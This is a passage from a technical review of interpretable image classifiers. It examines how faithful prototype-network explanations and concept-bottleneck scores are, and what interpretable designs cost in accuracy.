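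In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) instead try to train a more human sense of similarity into the network. They object that a single prototype in earlier networks can stand for several things. PIP-Net uses each feature in the backbone's last layer as a prototype, rather than storing prototype vectors to compare patches with. A softmax at every location turns the features into shares that sum to one, which pushes each patch to belong to a single prototype.

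Before PIP-Net learns any classes, training shows it two altered versions of the same image and rewards it for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. If $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ are the lists of shares for patch $i$ in the two versions, the alignment loss is

$$-\sum_i \log\left(z'_i \cdot z''_i\right).$$

Suppose there are two prototypes. If a patch has shares of (0.9, 0.1) in one version and (0.8, 0.2) in the other, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the shares in the second version are (0.1, 0.9), the dot product drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. A network could minimize this loss by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so another loss term encourages the use of all the prototypes across each batch of images. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), this training removes the need for projection, the step in which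 ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a real patch.

PIP-Net addresses the similarity problem more directly than adversarial training does, but it learns similarity from the image alterations its designers chose. If these don't include compression, the alignment loss doesn't discourage the network from relying on JPEG artefacts. The loss also rewards the network for representing two versions of the same patch similarly, but doesn't directly teach it to represent different-looking patches differently. This may be why a PIP-Net prototype can still mix dissimilar features. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows one that combines throats and heads of different colours.

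Newer designs each address part of the problem. *OPAL* (2026) says that PIP-Net's prototypes correspond to consistent parts of objects, but that it requires two training stages and two extra loss terms. It also describes LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape so that users can see which of them a match relies on. LucidPPN needs another model to find the object's parts before it can align its prototypes with them. Its explanation is more specific than a similarity score alone, but it still couldn't identify an artefact that is neither a colour nor a shape in the ordinary sense.

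### What one cell of the grid can see

The rectangle would still be in the wrong place even if the network judged similarity exactly as people do. The receptive field of a value inside a network is the set of pixels that can affect it. In a convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. Layers that shrink the feature maps make the field grow faster, and a deep network has dozens of layers.

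In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues calculated the receptive fields of the backbones that earlier prototype networks had used. In most of them, every vector in the final grid can depend on every pixel of the image. The smallest average field, in VGG-19, covered about 70% of the image. ProtoPNet nevertheless draws its rectangle around the top 5% of the enlarged similarity map, and the smooth enlargement makes it look as if each pixel was scored separately.

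The bottom-right cell of the grid may not describe the bottom right of the picture, so enlarging the grid can highlight the wrong area. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network. Its input is a 3 by 3 image that is black except for the top-left pixel. The first layer's filter has a single non-zero weight in its top-left corner, so it copies each value one step down and to the right, which moves the bright value to the centre. The second layer uses the same filter but applies it only at every other position. This produces a 2 by 2 grid with the bright value in the bottom-right cell. Enlarging that grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

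The example proves that a convolutional architecture doesn't guarantee a correct location, but it doesn't show how wrong the rectangles are in trained networks. There, a cell could depend mainly on the pixels beneath it, even if other pixels can also affect it.

### How far the rectangles miss

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's score depends on pixels outside the region it appears to match. For each CUB test photograph, they found the best-matching prototype and drew a rectangle around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the rectangle that would lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside, these changes would not affect it.

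The table shows results for four prototype networks with ResNet-34 backbones, before and after retraining with Sacha and colleagues' remedies. TesNet resembles ProtoPNet but measures similarity by projecting feature vectors onto the prototypes instead of by distance. The rectangle's shift is 100% minus the overlap between its old and new positions, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.

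| Network | Shift of the rectangle | Fall in similarity score | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
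| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

The fall in the similarity score is the clearest evidence of misplaced rectangles. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence because the altered area includes the rest of the bird. If the rectangle covers the head, changing the wing can legitimately change the predicted species through other prototypes. The benchmark also uses the most damaging changes found by a search, so ordinary variation in the background would probably have a smaller effect.

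ProtoPNet's score fell furthest, and because the score is logarithmic, a modest drop can reflect a large change in the underlying features. If the woodpecker's head score of 6.499 fell by 23.7%, to about 4.96, the squared distance to the prototype would have grown roughly fivefold. TesNet's score fell much less, even when the researchers removed its special loss terms, so they suspect that its similarity function is responsible for the smaller drop.

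Their main remedy is a misalignment loss. During training, the network processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's high-scoring region masked out. The loss penalises any difference between that prototype's two similarity maps. This makes the score depend more on the region the user will see, but it lengthens training by about 40%. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images with noise or grey, which takes less computation.

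On the birds, random masking alone cut ProtoPNet's fall in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On photographs of cars, masking alone did not help, but combining it with the loss function cut the fall from 28.4% to 1.3% without reducing accuracy. The remedies barely helped ProtoPool. For the other networks, they solve much of the location problem but not the similarity problem, because a score that comes entirely from the right pixels can still depend on something people can't see in them.

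### False alarms about the background

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the displayed patches by blacking out the pixels with the highest values in the enlarged map, up to 2% of the image, and measuring the average fraction of the similarity score that remained. A lower fraction means that the blacked-out pixels mattered more to the score. They compared the enlarged maps with random ones and with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts from a similarity score.

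For ProtoTree's prototypes on the CUB birds, 98% of the score remained after deletion with the enlarged map, compared with 99% for a random map and 78% for PRP. The enlarged map, which is the standard display, was therefore hardly better than a random one. It did far better on ProtoPNet, where 39% of the score remained, compared with 77% for a random map and 31% for PRP. ProtoPNet's photographs were cropped to the bird, which makes it harder for a rectangle to miss the bird entirely.

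The misplaced patches made ProtoTree look biased toward the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird's outline. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs counted as background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. The published tree that seems to separate catbirds from terns by a green leaf may therefore give that impression only because of how the patch was displayed. In a similar example from Xu-Darme and colleagues, a ProtoTree appears to compare branches, but the better maps show that the bird also affects the match.

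An imprecise patch can also hide a real bias. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the study, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display concealed the network's dependence on an irrelevant mark in the images of one class. Whether a prototype appears on the bird or on the background, a user therefore can't tell from it whether the network uses the background.

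The deletion results also weaken the argument from receptive fields. With ProtoPNet and a ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the pixels in the order given by PRP removed over 80% of the similarity score on average. For ProtoTree, the same drop took about 7%. The score can depend on the whole image, but a small group of pixels seems to account for most of it. Those pixels are hard to find, and enlarging the grid is a poor way to locate them.

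### Putting the evidence in the right place

Using PRP, a post-hoc method, to draw the patches means explaining part of a by-design model after training. Wolf and colleagues do the same with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when pixels are added to a blank image in every possible order. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the score is 0 with neither, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 5 with both. The first pixel adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The second adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 5, the score with both pixels.

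An exact calculation for a photograph would need too many runs to complete, so their method, ProtoPFaith, approximates the values. It explains the distance to a prototype and drops ProtoPNet's logarithm, so the distances feed into the logits linearly. The researchers then removed the highest-rated pixels from each prototype's source image and measured how much the distance grew. On the CUB birds, ProtoPFaith's maps scored 3.72 and ProtoPNet's own maps scored 0.0004.

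The gap of more than a thousandfold is much larger than the one Xu-Darme and colleagues found between enlarged maps and PRP for ProtoPNet. The two studies used different networks and measures, so the exact factor means little, but in both the standard display was less reliable.

Correcting the location made the explanations harder to read. ProtoPNet's maps showed compact patches, while most of ProtoPFaith's bird prototypes covered the body, the head and large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues accept this as a trade-off between clarity and faithfulness. They call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a set of axioms, including completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result applies to methods with those two properties, so even these maps may not show how the score would respond to a particular change in the input.

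Carmichael and colleagues avoid attribution by changing the network. Their PixPNet uses a backbone with a limited receptive field and displays exactly the region that each vector can depend on. It also makes each logit the sum of the ten similarity scores for its class. With a truncated VGG-13 backbone, each vector depends on about 10% of the image, roughly a 70 by 70 pixel square in a 224 by 224 image. Pixels outside that region cannot have affected the match, which is a stronger guarantee than any misalignment loss can provide. However, the region's boundary doesn't show which pixels inside it mattered.

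To test the display, Carmichael and colleagues started with random noise and restored the real pixels in the order given by a map until the similarity score recovered. With the VGG-13 version, recovery took 13% of the pixels using their map and 84% using an enlarged similarity map. PRP did badly in this test. On a ResNet-50, recovery took all the pixels with PRP, compared with 73% with their map and 98% with an enlarged similarity map. PRP's success in the deletion test may therefore not carry over to other networks and procedures.

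Small receptive fields reduce accuracy. The VGG-13 version classified 75.3% of the birds correctly, while a VGG-16 version whose vectors each see about half the image reached 79.8%. The most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, uses a backbone in which each vector can depend on the whole image. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts, but that can't be true of the most accurate version.

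Attention gives vision transformers the same problem. *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026) observes that concept- and prototype-based classifiers both read the evidence for a part at that part's location and assume it originated there. Its own design, like PixPNet, solves this problem by restricting what each score can depend on.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

The third conclusion, that the prediction needed the displayed prototype, is the hardest to check. Baniecki and Biecek tested how much accuracy depends on the prototypes' content by replacing all the bird prototypes in trained ProtoViT classifiers with patches of cars. For each prototype, they searched a collection of car photographs for the patch with the most similar internal features, and then they refitted the last layer.

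With the vision transformer CaiT as the backbone, accuracy on the CUB birds was 87.2% with bird prototypes and 85.7% with car prototypes. With two other transformers, switching from bird to car prototypes lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. The car prototypes also produced absurd explanations. In one, the main reason for predicting a least auklet, a small seabird, was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

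Refitting the last layer makes this less mysterious. Suppose the backbone represents a sparrow as $(1,0)$ and a tern as $(0,1)$, and the network uses these two vectors as prototypes. With a weight of 1 on the sparrow prototype and 0 on the tern prototype, the "sparrow" logit is 1 for the sparrow and 0 for the tern. Now replace the prototypes with car patches represented as $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The sparrow's cosine similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.6, and the tern's are 0.6 and 0.8. If refitting changes the weights to about 2.86 and −2.14, the "sparrow" logits are

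$$0.8(2.86) - 0.6(2.14) \approx 1, \qquad 0.6(2.86) - 0.8(2.14) \approx 0,$$

which are the same as before. The backbone had already separated the birds, and the last layer only needed reference points that preserve the separation. A real ProtoViT has 2,000 prototypes to use as reference points, which gives the last layer plenty to work with.

The experiment therefore shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The original classifier did depend on its bird prototypes, because its accuracy before refitting fell as Baniecki and Biecek replaced more of them. The replacements also weren't arbitrary, since some kept a visible property of the original, as when a black car door replaced a black wing. When the researchers instead used car patches in the normal projection step during training, the CaiT version reached only 74.5% accuracy.

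The usual argument for prototype explanations still applies to the manipulated network, because the network does compute the similarity between the eye and the headlight and use it to raise the auklet's logit. An explanation can therefore describe a step that the network performed without giving a person a usable reason for the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable and not inherently interpretable. Their results support the narrower claim that the architecture alone does not guarantee meaningful prototypes, but a particular network trained on birds could still have them.

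Prototypes can be redundant without any manipulation. Wolf and colleagues found duplicates in ProtoPNets trained normally on images of birds and dogs. In one network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, the prototypes of each class seemed to have collapsed into one, yet its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was still 79.8%. A reader shown a table of ten matches from such a network could mistake one piece of evidence for ten. PixPNet prevents exact duplicates by choosing the next most similar patch when two prototypes would otherwise use the same one. To find out whether a prediction depended on a prototype, researchers have to remove that prototype and leave the other weights unchanged, because refitting lets the remaining prototypes compensate for its removal.

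PIP-Net has no projection step, so the car substitution can't be applied to it. But Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who tampers with its training can make its predictions respond to a hidden cue that the explanations don't reveal. They also couldn't reproduce its reported ability to detect when an image is unfamiliar. Versions trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

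### Correcting prototypes by hand

Some researchers propose having people inspect the prototypes and fix the bad ones. ProtoPDebug, a system from 2023, uses human feedback to correct a prototype network, and Baniecki and Biecek suggest it as a possible defence against manipulation. *Personalized Interpretability* adds a similar step to PIP-Net. Its system, YoursProtoP, adjusts prototypes interactively to match the user's idea of which parts belong together. This directly addresses muddled prototypes, such as the one that mixes throats and heads, because the user can see the mixture.

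People can correct only the faults that the display reveals. Someone who deleted every ProtoTree prototype that appeared to show background would remove about a third of the prototypes, although PRP locates almost none of them in the background. They would also keep a prototype that matched birds by their JPEG artefacts, because its patches would look right. Human debugging therefore works best on a network whose prototype rectangles are already accurate, and it can't replace tests that alter the image and measure how the score changes.

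## Do concept bottleneck models decide through their concepts?

A concept bottleneck model's explanations are harder to check than a prototype network's, which show two pictures side by side so that a user can notice an absurd match. The concept bottleneck model shows a score for each named concept, such as 0.6 for "black wing", and the user can't see whether that score also depends on the beak or the background. The predictor can use everything the scores encode, and leakage occurs when this includes information about the class that isn't about the named concepts.

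### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, through only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left every 4 and 5 out of the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Neither concept was true of any remaining image, so a predictor given only the correct concept labels would be right half the time. Theirs was right 69% of the time.

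The encoder and the predictor each had two hidden layers of 128 units. They were trained sequentially, so the encoder's training objective did not include predicting parity.

The information passed through the concept scores because a probability contains more information than a yes or a no. An encoder that answers "no" to every image may still output 0.02 for one and 0.001 for another, depending on how far each image lies from the encoder's learned boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the digit images vary most. That position alone is enough to predict parity 86% of the time.

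Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version of the test with the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4" but no 3s or 4s in the data. Accuracy was 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% when they rounded each probability to 0 or 1. They also ran the test with 3s and 4s included. About a fifth of the digits are 3s or 4s in that case, so a predictor that recognises those and guesses the rest should score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$. The rounded concepts gave 59.6% and the probabilities 64.2%, so the probabilities still conveyed extra information when the concepts were relevant to the task.

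### Rounding the scores

Lockhart and colleagues conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, based on an experiment with meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and defined each concept as being on one side of a boundary. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
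|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding a probability to yes or no helps because the rounded value carries much less information. But several such values together still narrow down where an image lies in the data. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, and some combinations will be more common among odd digits than among even ones.

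Whether this counts as leakage depends partly on the definition. The yes-or-no values were the true labels of the random concepts, so they contained no other information, and Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more concerned that someone who saw 78% accuracy might conclude that the concepts are related to parity.

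Rounded concepts can also leak in the stricter sense if training is sequential. If the encoder regularly mistakes the shaded wings of one species for black wings, the predictor can learn to identify the species by this mistake.

Rounding also throws away the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues propose running the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounding each output, and averaging the results. On one artificial dataset, where an ambiguous concept was itself a sign of the class, this raised accuracy from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%. On the digits without 3s and 4s, accuracy stayed at 50.2%, as it should. Apart from the digits, they tested the method only on clusters of points in a plane, so it is unclear how well it would work on photographs.

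### One concept that does the work of ten

Shortly before the digit experiment, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues had reported leakage in jointly trained models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They retrained the knee x-ray models of Koh and colleagues with one concept instead of ten, and compared each with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. Depending on the concept, the root-mean-square error was between 0.59 and 0.80 for the oracle and between 0.44 and 0.50 for the joint model. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, so it predicted the grade almost as well from any one concept score as from all ten.

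The sequential and independent models came close to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that these models' encoders had no incentive to learn about the grade. But the sequential models did slightly better than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and equalled it for the other. Those small gains fit what Mahinpei and colleagues later found, that sequential training also leaks information.

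Margeloiu and colleagues also examined whether a concept score depends on the matching part of the image. They applied Integrated Gradients and two related methods to bird models that had predicted the concepts correctly. The saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened in both joint and independent models, so independent training, which limits leakage, did not tie the scores to the matching parts.

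The labels may be part of the cause. In the version of the bird data these models use, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels. An encoder can therefore get "black wing" right by recognising the species from its head. A model trained this way could fail on a bird with an unusual wing, which is when a birdwatcher would want to consult the concept.

The maps are weak evidence because they come from a handful of photographs, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing attribution methods are poorly suited to concept models. Repainting the wing and checking whether the score changes would be a better test. Designs like the one in *Keeping Parts Honest*, where each score can depend only on the patches of its own part, rule out this failure.

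### Measuring leakage

Two groups proposed measures of leakage in 2025 that use mutual information. The mutual information $I(a,b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. The entropy $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class $y$. For each concept, Parisini and colleagues compare what the model's score $\hat c_i$ reveals about the class with what the true label $c_i$ reveals:

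$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}.$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and negative values are set to zero. When odd and even digits are equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. A label that is always "no" provides 0 bits of information about parity. If a score let someone guess parity correctly 69% of the time, for odd and even digits alike, it would provide at least 0.11 bits, so its leakage would be at least 0.11. A second measure applies the same calculation to the information each score provides about the other concepts.

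Parisini and colleagues tested the leakage measures by replacing all of a model's concept scores with the true labels. This should lower class accuracy if the predictor relies on leaked information. Two of their models, trained on computer-generated 3D shapes, predicted essentially every concept and class correctly. After the replacement, one matched the accuracy of a predictor trained on true labels, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. The two models differed on the leakage measures but not on concept or class accuracy. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and on the CUB birds it was 0.72.

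They also looked for causes and found that leakage increased when training gave little weight to the concept labels. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 kinds of model when they removed some of the concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when a linear predictor had to learn a non-linear task. Training then distorts the concept scores to make up for what the linear predictor can't express, so choosing a linear layer because people can read its weights may make the scores harder to trust. Giving the concept labels more weight reduced leakage in models that pass on probabilities or logits, but never to zero.

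Concept embedding models, which pass vectors to the predictor, leaked information at every setting. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts from such a model left its accuracy almost unchanged. This makes it doubtful that the model decides through its concepts.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates leakage by training two classifiers. One predicts the class from the true concepts, and the other from the true concepts and the model's scores together. The leakage estimate is how much adding the scores reduces uncertainty about the class. Because this method considers all the scores at once, it can detect information spread over several of them, which a concept-by-concept measure can miss. On artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimate fell as the leakage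 did in nearly all settings. However, a few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, and the measure has had little testing on real images.

### Why training allows leakage

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the training objective. It rewards each score for containing enough information to recover its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. They argue that, in the worst case, one concept's representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. On this view, an ordinary concept bottleneck model has no true bottleneck, because it limits how many scores reach the predictor but not what each contains.

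Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a loss term that makes each score predictable from its concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. Suppose two black-winged birds of different species have scores of 2.2 and 3.8. Ordinary training can leave this gap because both scores clearly mean "present", and the predictor can use the gap to distinguish the species. The new term penalises each score by its squared distance from 3, which is 0.64 for both, and so brings the scores closer together. The encoder also adds random noise to the scores, which obscures any small gap that remains. A user who corrects a concept then knows which value to enter, whereas Koh and colleagues used percentiles as a makeshift substitute.

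To test the remedy, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the listed concepts explained. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, a withheld attribute irrelevant to the task, while the minimal model removed none. For withheld colours that were relevant to the task, the figure fell from 18.1% to between 0 and 2.5%, depending on the weight of the new term.

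The effect was much smaller on photographs. The figure fell from 3.8% for the ordinary model to 2.4% for the strictest minimal one on the CUB birds, and from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult when images vary a lot.

The strictest setting cut accuracy on Shapes3D from 100% to 30%. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this a fault, since the listed concepts were not enough to solve the task. The mildest setting is more puzzling, because it kept accuracy at 100% even though the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld colours. Evidently, a small amount of measured leakage can accompany a large effect on the predictions.

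Moreau and colleagues penalize leakage during training by adding a version of the CTL measure to the loss of a model that classifies news articles that include photographs. The concept values they treat as true come from software that compares each image and text with the concept names, so the quality of the penalty depends on that software.

### Random directions in place of concepts

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which fit concepts to a frozen backbone, nearly always depend on substitutes for proper labels. Their developers often cite classification accuracy as evidence that the method works. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accuracy shows that the concepts are meaningful by replacing the concept vectors with random directions in the backbone's feature space and training only the final linear layer.

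Accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks built from real concept lists were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks built from the same number of random directions. Results were similar on the birds and two other datasets.

This happens because enough random measurements preserve the original features. Suppose a backbone describes an image with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the "concept" scores are $2a+b$ and $a-b$. Adding the scores gives $3a$, so the final layer can recover $a$, and then $b$, and classify as if the bottleneck weren't there. Backbones use hundreds or thousands of features, but these tend to vary together in far fewer ways, so a moderate number of random measurements is enough.

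This result is for random directions, not random words. A CLIP-based bottleneck given random words would also compare image features with fixed vectors, so it might do well for the same reason. But word vectors are not spread evenly over the feature space, and the experiment doesn't show how many words would be needed. The result does show that high accuracy is no evidence that concepts are meaningful, much as the bird classifier with car patches showed for prototypes. It doesn't show that a model with real concepts makes no use of their meaning.

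### Concept scores that are simply wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore judge the concept scores directly. They call the part of the model that computes the scores faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on the task's own images. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness because it covers whether the "striped" score correctly reflects stripes in the image, but not how the model uses that score.

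Two problems can make concept scores inaccurate. The model may learn a concept from images unlike those in the task, such as learning "striped" from pictures of abstract patterns when the task involves animals. It may also learn from a vision-language model's labels that contain systematic mistakes. If the vision-language model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" score will respond to water. Random mistakes do much less harm because they tend to cancel out.

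To test this, they used Elements, a set of artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures, divided into 36 classes such as "red striped square". They ran each set of concept scores through both a layer trained on those scores in the usual way and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts correct on task images | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, fixed rule |
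|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed in the trained predictor's accuracy. With labels from Grounding DINO, which detects objects that match a text prompt, the trained predictor made no errors, while the fixed rule did little better than guessing. The 85% accuracy for concepts is less reassuring than it seems, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a detector that rarely finds one can still be right most of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that Grounding DINO often failed to detect the shapes and textures. Grounding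 DINO was trained on natural photographs, so these artificial images probably exaggerate how badly it would do in ordinary use.

The fixed rule also shows that a score can be wrong without leakage. Leakage requires a predictor that uses extra information in the scores, and the fixed rule uses each score only as a measure of its named concept. When the model had learned its concepts from visually different images, the rule was still wrong 79% of the time because the scores themselves were wrong. Removing leakage therefore doesn't correct a misnamed concept. Checking concept accuracy also doesn't reveal leakage. With true labels on task images, all the concepts were correct, but a leakage measure showed that the trained predictor also used information beyond them.

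Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check for each fault. For unsuitable training images, they train a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images using the backbone's features. The better it does, the larger the concept errors are likely to be. The correlation was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on the birds, and the check needs no concept labels for the task. For systematic mistakes, they measure how strongly the label errors correlate with the backbone's features, which requires some true labels. This second check isn't enough by itself, because it ranked Grounding DINO slightly ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 even though Grounding DINO's concepts gave by far the worst result with the fixed rule.

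### The case for allowing leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that useful models often need some of it, because concept lists are rarely complete. If a list includes "stripes" and "fur" but not "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts can't reliably identify a reptile. Espinosa Zarlenga also led the work on concept embedding models, which deliberately let extra information through.

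The main experiment uses the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained concept bottleneck model, which leaks very little, classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unlabelled scores reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. It also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts.

Leakage is "benign" in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense under two conditions. The extra part of the representation must contain the information that the class depends on and the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must be in a known place, so that a correction changes only that information. Even then, the predictor may not respond to the correction, so training also minimizes the classification error after true labels have replaced all the concept scores. Without this additional loss, the large hybrid model hardly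 responded to corrections.

The loss doesn't directly enforce the second condition. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks meet it anyway because keeping each concept where corrections occur is the simplest solution for training to find, but the evidence for this is indirect.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights of the final layers. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid model included on average 4.3 of the top five in the independent model. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Without the additional loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.0 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the main concepts have similar importance in both models, but the comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unlabelled scores, which could be large even if each weight is small. The gap of 26 percentage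 points in accuracy suggests that the combined effect is large.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than an equally partial explanation of an inaccurate one. But the two explanations are not equally partial, because if a model has no leakage, its 22 concepts account for its whole prediction, including its mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts or make corrections unreliable when conditions change, but sets these safety concerns aside as problems of neural networks in general.

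Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about incomplete concept lists. They think a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if no predictor can classify well from the true concepts and nobody can supply more concepts. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the tumour-grade score may come to encode that as well. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change the model's information about spread.

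That example violates Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition, because the extra information is inside the named score. A hybrid model could keep that information in the unlabelled scores, where correcting the grade would not change it. With a linear final layer, the logit would also split exactly into a part from the concepts and a part from everything else, and the software could show the doctor both. This split is informative only if the concept scores themselves contain no extra information. A concept embedding model's logit can't be split this way, because the same vector represents the concept and whatever else the predictor uses.

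## What does interpretability by design cost in accuracy?

On ImageNet, published B-cos networks range from 0.3 percentage points more accurate to 10.3 points less accurate than standard networks of the same architecture. A recent prototype network loses between 0.6 and 3 points, depending on the backbone. Concept bottleneck models often lose no accuracy, but much of their accuracy comes from information beyond the named concepts.

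### Comparing like with like

To measure how much accuracy an interpretable design loses, researchers have to compare two models that differ only in design. Both need the same backbone, pretraining, amount of further training, image size and crop. If one result averages the outputs of several networks, the other must too, because averaging usually raises accuracy by itself.

Arya and colleagues converted a small vision transformer, ViT-S, into a B-cos network, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points compared with a standard ViT-S given equal training. After 90 more epochs, the converted network scored 75.2% and the standard one scored 76.4%. The original ViT-S had scored 74.4% before the extra training, so comparing the converted network with that score would show a gain of 0.8 points and hide the loss.

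Differences in training can also make interpretable design appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. One set of ResNet-50 weights scores 80.9%, thanks to long training on heavily varied images. The B-cos network converted from it scored 77.3%, 3.6 points lower. But when Arya and colleagues fine-tuned the standard network in the same way, its score fell to 77.7%, so the B-cos design accounts for only 0.4 points of the loss and the fine-tuning recipe for the rest. A developer who already has the 80.9% network would still lose 3.6 points by switching.

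### B-cos networks trained from scratch

The main accuracy figures for B-cos networks come from Böhle and colleagues, who trained B-cos versions of many standard architectures on ImageNet in 2023. The table shows some of these figures.

| Architecture | Epochs | B-cos accuracy | Difference from standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
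| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7% | −4.4 |
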